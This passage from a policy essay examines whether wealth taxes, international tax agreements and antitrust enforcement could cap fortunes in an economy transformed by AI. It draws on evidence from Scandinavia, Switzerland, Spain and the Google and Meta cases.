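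Sweden's experience suggests that better reporting would not have been enough. Swedish banks sent detailed records of each customer's assets to the tax office, which filled in most of the tax return itself. But from 1991 the law exempted shares in unlisted companies and private businesses in which the owner held more than 25 percent. The richest households paid about 0.5 percent of their wealth on average, a third of the 1.5 percent rate in the law.

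Saez and Zucman conclude that Europe's wealth taxes failed for political rather than economic reasons. The evidence on exemptions supports this conclusion, but a cap would have to withstand the same political pressure. They recommend a high threshold, so that owners of ordinary houses and small firms have no reason to ask for relief. California's billionaire tax had such a threshold, but its opponents still persuaded many voters that it would be extended to ordinary savings.

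### Moving, hiding and saving less

An owner can respond to a wealth tax by leaving the country, hiding or relabeling assets, or saving less. All three reduce government revenue, but only saving less helps limit the owner's fortune.

The best evidence on emigration comes from Sweden, where a surprise election result in 2006 led to the wealth tax's repeal. Jakobsen and colleagues compared the richest 2 percent of households, who had paid the tax, with households too poor to owe it, before and after repeal. Repeal made the wealthy 30 percent less likely to leave. But only about 0.2 percent of people in the top tenth had been leaving each year, and about half of wealthy emigrants returned within ten years. A large change in departures therefore has a small effect on the number of wealthy residents, about 2 percent in the long run for each percentage point of tax. Two Danish reforms gave similar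 results, although Denmark's tax had covered business assets in full.

Denmark also provides the best-known evidence on how wealth taxes affect the wealth people build up. In *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (2020), Katrine Jakobsen and three colleagues studied a 1989 reform that cut the top rate from 2.2 to 1 percent. After eight years, the very wealthy people who gained from the cut had roughly 30 percent more taxable wealth than similar people it did not affect. Even if nobody had changed their behavior, the tax they no longer paid would have added about 10 percent. The rest could be extra saving or less avoidance. From these results, Jakobsen and colleagues calculate that for each dollar a higher wealth tax should raise, the government loses 22 cents to migration and 54 cents to lower saving, avoidance and evasion.

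It is unclear how much of the 54 cents is saving. Ring (2021), in *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving*, found that a wealth tax can raise saving. The Norwegian tax office's formula for valuing houses changed abruptly at certain boundaries, so similar households on either side owed different amounts. Those who owed more saved more, mainly by earning more from work, which they could not do after full automation.

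### Why people move more readily within a country

Swiss cantons set their own wealth tax rates, and responses there look far larger. In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, Brülhart et al. (2022) used tax records from two cantons and found that a cut of one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43 percent after six years. They attributed about a quarter of the increase to people moving and a fifth to higher house prices. Extra saving could explain only a small part of the rest. Swiss banks do not report customers' accounts to the tax office, so much of the increase was probably existing wealth that had gone unreported.

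When Spain restored the wealth tax in 2011, Madrid kept its rate at zero while other regions began charging it. Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano found in *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* that five years later the number of wealthy people in Madrid had risen by 10 percent relative to other regions. Smaller tax differences among the other regions had no visible effect. This pattern would make sense if many people falsely claimed to live in Madrid, since a false address saves the most tax where the rate is zero.

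The smallest of these tax havens was Bø, a municipality in northern Norway that cut its wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 0.35 percent in 2021. Iacono and Smedsvik's *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* found that average taxable wealth there rose by the equivalent of 60 percent for each percentage point cut from the rate. The Cato Institute's *Even Where They Still Exist, Wealth Taxes Are Costly* cites this result as evidence of how easily wealth escapes taxation.

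| Place | Change | Response | How owners responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Denmark | National cuts and repeals | 2% more wealthy taxpayers per point | Moving between countries |
| Swiss cantons | Differences in rates | At least 43% more reported wealth per point | About a quarter by moving, much of the rest probably by reporting more |
| Madrid | Zero rate from 2011 | 10% more wealthy taxpayers in five years, relative to other regions | Changing residence, perhaps only on paper |
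| Bø | Cut of half a point | 60% more taxable wealth per point | Partly by moving |

If moving explains a quarter of the Swiss response, it added about 10 percent to reported wealth for each percentage point cut from the tax rate. That is still about five times the Scandinavian figure, though the Swiss figure measures wealth and the Scandinavian one measures the number of people.

One would expect a larger response within a country than between countries. Someone who moves from Barcelona to Madrid keeps the same language, citizenship and often the same job, and pays no exit tax. A family with homes in both cities may only have to say that it spends most of the year in one of them. Comparing regions can also exaggerate the effect. If 5 percent of one region's taxpayers move to another region of the same size, the gap between the two is 10 percent, though the country has lost nobody. A small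 place can also grow by a large percentage with very few arrivals, and Iacono and Smedsvik stress how few taxpayers moved to Bø.

### Norway's departures

The most recent evidence on emigration comes from Norway, which raised its top wealth tax rate to 1.1 percent in 2022. Related changes to valuation rules and dividend taxes hit business owners harder. Blandhol found that the share of affected households leaving the country rose from 0.2 percent a year to more than 2 percent in the year of the reform.

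Marius Ring, who also wrote the saving study, has estimated how much revenue Norway lost when rich people left because of its wealth tax reforms. *Norway's Wealth Taxes Drive a Few Rich People Away But Don't Hurt* (Heidelberger, 2026) quotes the summary of his October 2026 working paper, which found that at most 100 people left because of the reforms, nearly all from the richest 0.1 percent. Wealth tax revenue rose 71.5 percent between 2021 and 2024, and Ring estimates it would have risen 75 percent if they had stayed. The effective tax rate on an extra krone of business wealth rose from 0.47 to 0.88 percent, according to Мінфін's *Норвегія підвищила податок на багатство* (2026).

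Critics describe a larger exodus. Birrell, in *Wealth taxes are making Norway poorer*, writes that at least 100 of Norway's 400 top taxpayers have left. He appears to count everyone who left, while Ring tries to count only those who would otherwise have stayed. The Cato Institute cites an estimate by Norway's finance ministry that emigrants in 2022 and 2023 took about $15 billion of untaxed income with them, which would have yielded more than $5 billion in tax. Ring's revenue figures cover only the wealth tax.

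Both sides' figures reflect how concentrated the tax base is. More than half a million Norwegians, about a tenth of the population, pay the wealth tax, yet revenue fell by 2 percent because about 100 of them left. Those who left had been paying, on average, more than a hundred times as much as the average taxpayer.

The effect can be much larger with a high threshold. Saez and Zucman report that people in the richest 1 percent own about three times the threshold on average. In the distribution economists usually fit to such fortunes, the richest fraction p of taxpayers then own

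(3p^(1/3) − p)/2

of all the wealth above the threshold. For the richest 1 percent of taxpayers this comes to 32 percent, and for the richest 2 percent it is 40 percent. If 2 percent of taxpayers leave and they are typical, the base shrinks by 2 percent. If they are the richest, the government loses 40 percent of it, along with the owners a cap was meant for.

The evidence is mixed on what happens to companies whose owners emigrate. In Sweden, Jakobsen and colleagues found that employment in these firms fell by 33 percent on average, mostly because some closed, though other Swedish firms absorbed 45 percent of the closed ones. Blandhol found that Norwegian firms lost 12.6 percent of their revenue when the owner left. Ring found no fall in investment. The Swedish estimates show a small effect on the national economy, with a tax increase of one percentage point lowering output by 0.1 percent.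 *Norway's lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) reports a much larger estimate from Blandhol, who expects Norway's latest changes to reduce output by 1.3 percent in the long run.

French departures were also few. France's Council of Economic Analysis reported in 2025 that about 0.2 percent of the wealthiest households leave each year, a lower rate than in the general population. Departures fell and returns rose after France repealed the wealth tax in 2018, but it cut taxes on dividends and capital gains at the same time, so the repeal may explain only part of the change.

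### The votes of 2025 and 2026

France came close to a tax without the old exemptions. Zucman proposed that anyone with more than €100 million should pay at least 2 percent of their wealth, including shares in their own companies, in total taxes each year. This would have applied to about 1,800 households. The National Assembly passed the proposal by 116 votes to 39 in February 2025, when most deputies were absent, and the Senate rejected it in June. In October, during the budget debate, the Assembly voted it down by 228 to 172.

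A month later, Swiss voters voted on a 50 percent tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs, which the youth wing of the Social Democrats had proposed to pay for climate policy. Several owners of family companies said they would have to sell or emigrate. About 78 percent voted no, a far heavier defeat than California's billionaire tax suffered. Even a 50 percent rate was below the 65 percent needed for a cap in the slow economy if estates pass on every 30 years. The Swiss do accept an annual wealth tax that raises more than any other in Europe, but its rates are low and many people pay it.

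Spain instead added a national "solidarity tax" on fortunes above €3 million in late 2022, and let taxpayers subtract whatever wealth tax they had paid to their region. A region could then no longer save its richest residents any money by setting a zero rate. The Constitutional Court upheld the tax in 2023, and the Madrid region changed its law so that the revenue from its residents would go to the region rather than to the national government.

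Spain's top wealth tax rate is 3.5 percent, the same as the cap in the slow economy. But Spain also limits combined wealth and income taxes to 60 percent of taxable income, which can cut an owner's wealth tax bill by up to 80 percent. An owner who reports almost no income would then pay about 0.7 percent. The law also fully exempts many stakes in family businesses.

Norway's wealth tax survived the September 2025 election, in which it was a central issue. Labour stayed in power and offered the other parties a broad tax deal that would keep the wealth tax in some form. A commission that reported in June 2026 focused partly on the exit tax. According to Mondaq's *Exit Tax Reform* (2026), all but three of its members wanted to keep the rule that emigrants must pay within 12 years. The minority argued that the wealth tax and the exit tax together lead founders to consider leaving before they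 start a business.

Norway's budget for 2027 barely changes the wealth tax. It raises the threshold from 1.9 to 1.99 million kroner, or about $200,000, according to Thommessen's *Statsbudsjettet 2027* (2026), and leaves larger reforms to negotiations next year. The Conservatives and the Progress Party want to abolish the tax. Vangsnes (2026), in *Liten grunn til å tro at han vil våge å gjøre det*, complains that Labour wants to keep it without explaining why some assets should still get favorable treatment. Denmark's Social Democrats campaigned in 2026 on bringing back the wealth tax there, but the richest Danes were spared, according to Bonde (2026) in *Norges rigeste kan spare enorme beløb på lavere formueskat*.

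### From 1 percent to a cap

None of these taxes came close to capping a reinvestor's share of wealth. In the slow economy, an untaxed reinvestor doubles its share in about 20 years. Doubling would take 23 years at the 0.5 percent that wealthy Swedes actually paid, and less than 21 at the 0.15 percent that the richest French households paid. The continued rise of large fortunes in Europe is therefore weak evidence about whether a tax high enough to cap that share would work.

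The studies of how owners respond are also a poor guide to higher rates. In the previous section, the Scandinavian migration estimate implied that a 10 percent tax would leave 82 percent of taxable wealth in place. With the Swiss figure, the same tax leaves only 3 percent, and revenue peaks at a rate of about 2.8 percent, below the cap in the slow economy. The results differ largely because the taxes worked differently. A country that taxes all assets alike and whose banks report every account should be closer to the Scandinavian figure than the Swiss one.

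Even a perfectly designed 1 percent tax, however, would mainly show which owners hardly care where they live. Over ten years it takes about a tenth of a fortune, and many people will pay that to stay near their family, friends and business. A 10 percent tax takes 63 percent over the same period. An owner whose only aim is to hold as much capital as possible would have a much stronger reason to leave than any Norwegian has had so far.

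## Agreements between countries to tax mobile capital

An owner gains by moving only if the new country taxes less and the old one cannot collect the difference. Governments have weakened tax competition in two ways. They have required banks to report foreign customers, so money held abroad is no longer hidden. They have also agreed that if one country taxes a company's profits too lightly, others may collect the rest.

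### The end of most bank secrecy

For decades, tax offices could do little about undeclared accounts in Switzerland because Swiss law barred banks from disclosing them. In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). Trammell and Patel recount that foreign banks faced a 30 percent tax on all payments from the United States if they failed to report their American account holders, and that this threat led Switzerland to abandon its bank secrecy.

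Even a bank with few American customers usually owns American securities. Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of American bonds that pay 4 percent a year, and its secret American customers keep $500 million in accounts that charge fees of 1 percent a year. The bank earns $5 million a year from those customers, but the withholding tax would cost it $120 million a year, so it will report them or close their accounts.

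Other governments soon wanted the same information. The OECD published a common standard in 2014, and tax offices began exchanging account data under it in 2017. More than 100 jurisdictions now do so automatically every year. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute that Zucman directs, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households held financial wealth worth about 10 percent of world output in tax havens in 2022, the same as in 2013. Most of this wealth went undeclared in 2013, but only about a quarter escaped tax in 2022. The estimate depends on an assumption about how faithfully banks report.

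*The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai 2026) cites campaigners' estimates that countries still lose $169 billion a year in tax to wealthy individuals who hide money offshore and $311 billion to multinationals that shift profits. Countries mainly exchange information about financial accounts, so an owner can still hide wealth by buying a house abroad through a company. The United States has not joined the common reporting standard and sends other countries less information than it receives.

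Automatic exchange of financial information makes it much easier for a majority that wants a cap to enforce a tax on residents' worldwide wealth, but it doesn't stop owners from avoiding the tax by openly moving to a country without one.

### A minimum tax that other countries can collect

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed to a 15 percent minimum tax on the profits of multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Crowe's *OECD Pillar 2 Side-by-Side Package* explains that the minimum applies separately in each jurisdiction where a company operates, so high taxes in one cannot make up for low taxes in another.

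Suppose a German company has a subsidiary in a tax haven that earns $100 million and pays 5 percent. The tax is $10 million short of the minimum, and the rules give three governments or groups of governments a chance to collect it, in this order:

1. The haven can charge the $10 million itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, Germany can charge the parent company.
3. If Germany has not adopted the rules either, other countries where the company operates can divide the $10 million among themselves, according to how many of its employees and how much of its physical property each one has.

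The company pays $15 million in every case, so the haven can no longer attract it with a 5 percent rate. If the haven refuses to collect the additional $10 million a year, other governments will collect it instead.

Havens' responses fit this logic. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large windfalls from the tax. Guernsey's treasury lead told the newspaper that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving because of it. But havens' revenue does not show whether multinationals pay more tax in total. Governments may also start to compete through subsidies instead.

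The rules also exempt a normal return on payroll and physical assets, and this exemption will fall to 5 percent of their value by 2033. A data center that earns 5 percent a year on its assets could then owe no top-up tax, while one that earns 100 percent would owe it on nearly all its profit.

### The American exemption

The third step in the list would have let foreign governments tax profits that American companies earned in the United States, if American tax on them fell below 15 percent. The Trump administration withdrew from the agreement in January 2025. That May, Congress considered section 899, which would have added a tax on certain payments to people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", including the one allowed by the third step. According to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*, the G7 group of rich countries agreed in June to exempt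 American companies, and the administration then encouraged Congress to drop section 899.

On January 5, 2026, the OECD announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had agreed to the exemption, RSM reports. From 2026, groups with an American parent company can opt out of the second and third steps for their operations at home and abroad. The stated reason is that American law already taxes their profits enough. They still pay domestic top-up taxes wherever a country charges them. The United States was the only country that qualified for the exemption when it took effect.

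If the company in the example were American, only the haven could now collect the $10 million under the agreement. The United States has its own tax on foreign profits, but it pools profits from different countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another. A haven might therefore attract American companies again by scrapping its top-up tax.

Sparing only American companies would be costly for a haven. Guidance in September 2026 confirmed that a tax generally does not count toward the minimum if it applies only to companies that would otherwise owe a top-up elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework For Legislative Reviews*. If a haven taxed a German company but spared an American one, Germany might still charge the German company the full top-up. The haven must therefore either tax both or give up the revenue from the German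 one.

Some corporate groups may also respond by moving their parent company to the United States, a possibility raised in Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors*. The minimum tax remains in force elsewhere, and participating countries are about to start reviewing one another's laws, but it no longer fully covers the United States, where most of the largest AI companies are based.

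### Proposals to tax the very rich

The minimum tax applies to companies, not their owners. When Brazil chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2024, it asked Zucman to design a similar minimum for billionaires. He proposed the 2 percent minimum that French deputies later voted on, which counts all the taxes a person pays. He estimated that it would raise $200 billion to $250 billion from about 3,000 people. G20 leaders endorsed the aim of taxing the very rich effectively but did not adopt the tax.

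Zucman writes in Project Syndicate's *Taxing the Superrich Is More Possible* that billionaires' wealth has grown from less than 3 percent of world output in 1993 to 13 percent. That share grew by 4 to 5 percent a year, although part of the growth comes from new billionaires. A 2 percent minimum tax on billionaires' wealth would have offset less than half of this growth, even if they had previously paid no tax.

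The United Nations is negotiating a broader tax convention, which African countries began pushing for in 2022. The sixth of nine planned sessions opened in Nairobi on November 30, 2026, and the final text is due in September 2027. Only eight countries, all wealthy, voted against the terms of the talks, but they included Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which withdrew from the talks in February 2025.

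*UN tax convention*, the campaign group Tax Justice Network's running log of the talks, describes the Nairobi debate on Article 6, which covers very rich individuals. The draft commits governments to "explore" ways of taxing them. Sierra Leone's delegate complained that the wording "ensures effective discussion about taxation" and asked for an obligation to act. Malaysia opposed any global wealth tax, and several countries wanted to decide for themselves who counts as rich. Negotiators had already removed a plan for a global registry of assets, according to National Herald's *Fossil fuel firms may face global climate tax under proposed UN framework*. Even if countries adopt the convention on time, Article 6 would leave any wealth tax to national legislatures.

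The most ambitious plan comes from the World Inequality Lab, a Paris research group that Piketty helps lead, which published its *Global Justice Report* on June 4, 2026. Global Justice Project's *Chapter 2. How to Get There* sets out a yearly global wealth tax with no exemptions. The tax starts at 10 times average world wealth, or about €1.1 million per adult. The rate applies to the whole fortune and rises with its size, reaching 5 percent at €11 million, 10 percent at €55 million and 20 percent at about €550 million. The thresholds are multiples of average wealth, so they would keep pace with an economy that grew very fast.

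Owners could pay by handing over shares to a World Sovereign Fund, which would hold about 10 percent of the world's capital by 2035. Piketty told Daily Maverick that the tax is a transfer of assets rather than income, so owners don't need cash. The fund would keep the shares, reinvest part of its income and distribute the rest to every country, in equal amounts per person, to help pay for climate investment, education and health. In the Lab's simulation, the share of personal wealth held by the richest 0.001 percent of people falls from 6.4 percent in 2025 to 0.05 percent in 2100.

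Only this last plan's rate is high enough for a cap in both hypothetical economies used earlier. The table converts each tax into a yearly percentage of a reinvestor's fortune.

| Tax | Slow economy | Fast economy |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate minimum, 15% of profits | 1.1% | 15% |
| Zucman's minimum for billionaires | At most 2% | At most 2% |
| World Inequality Lab's top rate | 20% | 20% |
| Rate needed for a cap | 3.5% | 10% |

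The corporate minimum tax is less adequate in the fast economy than it looks, because it also falls on small shareholders. If their wealth grows more slowly because they earn lower returns, and everyone pays 15 percent of their returns in tax, the gap in growth rates shrinks only from 10 percentage points to 8.5.

### Why agreements hold or break

A country outside an agreement gains by attracting the capital that members tax. Call that gain D, the damage that sanctions would do to the country S, and the chance that members really impose them p. The country does better by joining if

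pS > D.

The threat of sanctions is believable only if member countries expect to gain more from imposing them than they would lose. FATCA met this condition because Americans would have lost little if they had to use other banks. Its sanction would also have badly hurt a Swiss bank, which would have lost 30 percent of its payments from the United States.

Governments need less resolve to enforce the minimum tax, because a government that collects the tax another country did not charge keeps the money. But the other country can make collection expensive by retaliating, as the United States threatened to do with section 899. The size of its market allowed the United States both to end Swiss bank secrecy and to weaken the minimum tax.

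*Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* finds that sanctions can enlarge a climate coalition that is already large, but that retaliation can destabilize a small one. A group of mid-sized countries that tried to tax American billionaires' foreign assets would be like the small coalition, and so vulnerable to retaliation.

Tove Maria Ryding of Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups, is more optimistic about acting without the United States. In Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*, she argues that the talks may achieve more without it, and that American companies will have to follow the rules of any country where they want to do business. American companies still pay the domestic top-up taxes, which supports her argument, but those taxes reach only profits earned in the country that charges them, not a founder's worldwide fortune.

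Agreements are also harder to keep if some members always pay more than they receive. According to the Global Justice Project's *Chapter 4. Political Strategies*, taxpayers in North America and Oceania would pay an average of 4.2 percent of their region's output each year until 2100 under the World Inequality Lab's plan, and the region would get back 2.2 percent. Sub-Saharan Africa would pay 1.1 percent of its output and get back 8.8 percent. Most North Americans would not owe the wealth tax, so a majority there might still favor the plan. But their government could promise them more by taxing the same owners and keeping all the revenue.

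### A haven that outgrows its sanctioners

Trammell and Patel argue that sanctions against havens work today because havens have few workers and therefore small economies, which the rest of the world can cut off without losing much. Once robots replaced workers, the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined, and could then threaten anyone who tried to sanction it. In the terms above, D would rise, S would fall because the haven would need less from abroad, and p would fall because governments would be afraid to act.

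A haven would need time to outgrow the rest of the world. If it attracts a steady fraction of the world's new investment, its share of the world's capital moves toward that fraction, so it has to attract more than half to hold more than all other countries combined. Suppose that it starts with almost no capital and attracts three-quarters of new investment, and that old equipment elsewhere does not wear out. In the slow economy, where total wealth grows at 4 percent a year, it would own half the world's capital after about 27 years. In the fast economy, it would take about 15 months.

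Governments could probably respond within 27 years. The first exchanges under the common standard came seven years after FATCA, and the UN convention will have taken at least five years from the first resolution to a final text. Either pace would be too slow in the fast economy unless the sanctions were already in place when the capital began to move.

The haven's need for imports is a stronger check. It would have to import generators, its first robots, and chips that only a few companies can make. Fast depreciation makes AI capital easy to move, but it also makes the haven vulnerable if its imports are cut off. If chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, a haven that could neither import nor make new ones would lose more than half the value of its stock in two years. Sanctions would therefore work until the haven could produce its own chips, which would require a long chain of specialized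 suppliers. But exporting countries would have to give up their best customer, and one important exporter could break the embargo.

A haven also needs energy and land to be dangerous. Jersey covers about 120 square kilometers. Covering all of it with solar panels would produce only a few gigawatts on average, enough for a handful of the largest data centers. A likelier threat is a big country with plenty of energy, such as a Gulf state, or an economy already too large to sanction. The United States is not a tax haven in the usual sense, but its exemption shows that a country can win special treatment without first outgrowing the rest of the world.

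Nobody could hide such a boom. Satellites can photograph power plants and factories, and exporters know what they ship, whereas a secret bank account leaves no trace outside the bank. Members would probably learn of the danger early, but they would still have to agree to act while the haven was small, when many of them might prefer to compete for the same investment.

Trammell and Patel see a "tenuous hope" in AI itself. It could improve monitoring, so that countries that defect are exposed and punished sooner. AI systems might also commit governments to sanctions they would otherwise abandon once the cost became clear, which would raise p.

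Monitoring is the more plausible part of this hope, because automatic exchange of information has already shown that information can reduce evasion. But negotiators dropped the asset registry from the UN draft, and better software would not have persuaded governments that did not want one. Owners could also use AI labor to design structures that are harder to trace. Commitment also depends on willing governments, which would first have to agree to hand over the decision. A haven could likewise commit itself to retaliating whatever the consequences, and if both sides made such commitments, neither could back down.

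## Antitrust and regulation of the largest firms

A government that cannot tax an owner's worldwide fortune still has authority over the firms that do business in its territory. Most of its powers over them, including antitrust law, apply to a firm's conduct or market share, and the owners can keep getting richer even if the firm obeys every rule.

### What antitrust law controls

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. It also forbids *monopolization*, which means gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals instead of offering a better product. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government block a merger that may substantially lessen competition. Both laws concern *market power*, a firm's ability to keep its price above the level that competition would allow. A firm that wins an entire market with a better product breaks neither law, however large it becomes.

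The antitrust test is harm to competition, not the size of an owner's fortune. An investor who bought the leading firm in each of a hundred unrelated industries would own much of the economy, but the government would have little ground to object because every market would have as many competitors as before.

Antitrust can still slow a fortune's growth if some of that growth comes from monopoly profits. Suppose 2 percentage points of the reinvestor's 7.5 percent return in the slow economy come from a monopoly. Ending the monopoly would then slow the fortune as much as a 2 percent wealth tax. To cap the fortune's share, antitrust would have to remove the whole 3.5-point gap, which it can do only if the owner's entire advantage comes from monopoly.

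### Standard Oil's shareholders after 1911

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled about 90 percent of American oil refining by 1880, after buying out competitors and negotiating secret rebates from railroads. The journalist Ida Tarbell turned public opinion further against it with a history of the company that *McClure's Magazine* published from 1902 to 1904. President Theodore Roosevelt's administration sued in 1906, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up the company.

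The order separated Standard Oil's parent company from 33 subsidiaries. Shareholders received a proportional stake in each, so Rockefeller kept his share of about a quarter in all 34 companies. According to Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998), shares in Standard Oil of New York rose from $260 to $580 between January and October 1912, and shares in Standard Oil of Indiana rose from $3,500 to $9,500. Roosevelt joked during his 1912 campaign that Wall Street was now praying for another dissolution. Chernow puts Rockefeller's fortune at about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913.

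The breakup of Standard Oil may not have caused the rise in John D. Rockefeller's fortune. Americans were buying cars, which increased demand for gasoline, and investors were learning for the first time how profitable the company's subsidiaries were. But Rockefeller, the richest man in the country, still tripled his fortune within two years of the government winning its case. His fortune shrank later because he gave most of it to foundations and to his son. A breakup can reduce owners' wealth if the government also takes their shares, as the occupation authorities did with Japan's conglomerates after 1945.

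### AT&T and Microsoft

The breakup of AT&T increased competition in long-distance service. The company owned most local telephone networks, the main long-distance network and the factories that made its equipment. The Justice Department sued in 1974, arguing that AT&T used its local monopolies to shut out rivals in the other two businesses. In 1982 the company agreed to give up the local networks, and on January 1, 1984, they became seven regional companies. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent to under 60 percent within ten years.

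AT&T's shareholders also kept their ownership of all the parts after the breakup, receiving one share in each regional company for every ten AT&T shares they held. AT&T had about three million shareholders, none with a stake like Rockefeller's in Standard Oil, so the case had little to do with large fortunes. The regional companies later merged with one another, and one of them bought AT&T in 2005.

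Microsoft fought a court-ordered breakup and won. The Justice Department and 20 states sued in 1998, accusing it of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly from rival web browsers. In June 2000 a judge ordered the company split in two, with one company for Windows and another for the rest of its software. A year later the D.C. Circuit appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the breakup, partly because the judge had held no hearing on the remedy. The Justice Department, by then under George W. Bush instead of Bill Clinton, dropped its request for a breakup and settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct.

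AT&T was also easier to divide than Microsoft because its local networks already belonged to separate subsidiaries. Microsoft was a single company whose programmers worked on shared code.

### Google and Meta

The Microsoft decision still protects large technology companies from being broken up. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that courts now require a "significant causal connection" between a company's illegal conduct and its monopoly before ordering a breakup. A company that became dominant partly through good products can therefore break the law to keep its position and still avoid a breakup.

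In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in web search by paying phone makers and browser developers to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and, if other remedies failed, its Android operating system. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta refused to order either sale because Google had not used Chrome or Android to carry out the illegal restraints. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data and results with competitors for six years.

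Google can still pay to be the default search engine. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) notes that Judge Mehta expected no rival to outbid it. A group of states has asked the appeals court to ban these payments. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) reports their argument that Google could otherwise use money from its past violations to buy its future position. That comes closer than most antitrust arguments to treating accumulated wealth as a problem in itself.

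MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that the remedies took effect in February 2026, but that Google did not yet have to share any data in May because nobody had settled the license terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies would qualify. Google also wants the court to stop AI companies such as OpenAI from receiving the data. If they qualify, the remedy will help some very large companies grow at another's expense. Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026) reports that by late October Judge Mehta was worried that the preparations were still taking too long.

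Google lost a second case in April 2025, when Judge Leonie Brinkema found that it had illegally tied its ad exchange to the software publishers use to sell advertising space. In September 2026 she refused to order Google to sell the exchange. The government had not found a plausible buyer. Moving systems of that size has taken other companies five to eight years, whereas rules on conduct could be fully in place within 15 months.

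These rules can still cost Google money. The government's own expert estimated that ending one of the banned pricing practices would cut the exchange's fee from 20 percent of each sale to about 16.6 percent. As the Department of Justice (2026) emphasizes, Brinkema accepted that denying Google the profits of its illegal conduct was a proper aim. But she rejected the government's request that Google pay half its net revenue from the two products into escrow. The escrow payments would have taken money from Google directly, while in a forced sale the buyer would have paid Google for the business.

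The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which regulators had not opposed at the time. Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions* reports that Meta won in November 2025, when a judge decided that it had no monopoly in social media. *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the FTC argues on appeal that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not by the time of the trial. If the judge was right, the government can lose a case because the market changed before the trial.

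| Case | Government sued | What happened to the breakup | Time from lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | Supreme Court upheld it in May 1911 | 4½ years |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Company agreed, and it took effect in January 1984 | 9 years |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Appeals court threw it out in June 2001 | 3 years |
| Google, search | October 2020 | Judge refused it in September 2025; both sides appealed | Over 6 years by the appeal hearing |
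| Meta | December 2020 | Company won in November 2025; the FTC appealed | Over 6 years by the appeal hearing |
| Google, advertising | January 2023 | Judge refused it in September 2026 | Nearly 4 years, without a final judgment |

The D.C. Circuit will hear the Google search and Meta appeals in January 2027 (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). In Google's advertising case, Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported in mid-November that the two sides were still working through the final judgment and that Google intended to appeal. The government's cases against Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial.

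### Six years of growth

Google's founders grew much richer during the search case. *Forbes* put Sergey Brin's fortune at $65.7 billion in September 2020, a month before the lawsuit, and KTVU put it at $231 billion in November 2026, an increase of more than 20 percent a year.

During a six-year case, a reinvestor's fortune would grow by nearly 60 percent in the slow economy and about 400-fold in the fast one. Most other fortunes in the fast economy would grow enormously too, but the reinvestor's share of all wealth would still rise by about four-fifths before the first appeal was over.

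Fast change also makes judges less willing to order a breakup. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* reports Judge Brinkema's concern that nobody could predict the advertising market three to five years ahead, and that appeals would probably delay a forced sale even longer. Courts could use AI to read evidence and draft opinions faster. But an economy that doubles every year would be much harder to predict than an ordinary technology market, so judges would have even more reason to prefer rules that can take effect quickly.

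### Limiting what owners may earn

Electric utilities face a rule that acts directly on owners' returns. A second set of power lines would be wasteful, so many American states give one company a local monopoly and have a commission set its prices. Under *rate-of-return regulation*, the commission allows the company a yearly revenue of

R = O + sB,

where O is its operating costs, including depreciation and taxes, B is the *rate base*, or the value of its equipment after depreciation, and s is the allowed rate of return. Suppose a utility has $10 billion of equipment, half financed by shareholders and half by lenders. If the commission allows shareholders 10 percent and lenders charge 5 percent, s is 7.5 percent. With $2 billion of operating costs, the company can collect $2.75 billion a year, and the commission sets the price of electricity to bring in that amount.

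The commission chooses s after a hearing, where the company, consumer advocates and the commission's own staff present competing estimates of what investors require. The Constitution limits how low the commission can set s. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court said that shareholders should earn a return comparable to returns in other businesses with similar risks. In the fast economy, where those businesses might earn 100 percent, this standard would entitle a utility's shareholders to a similar return.

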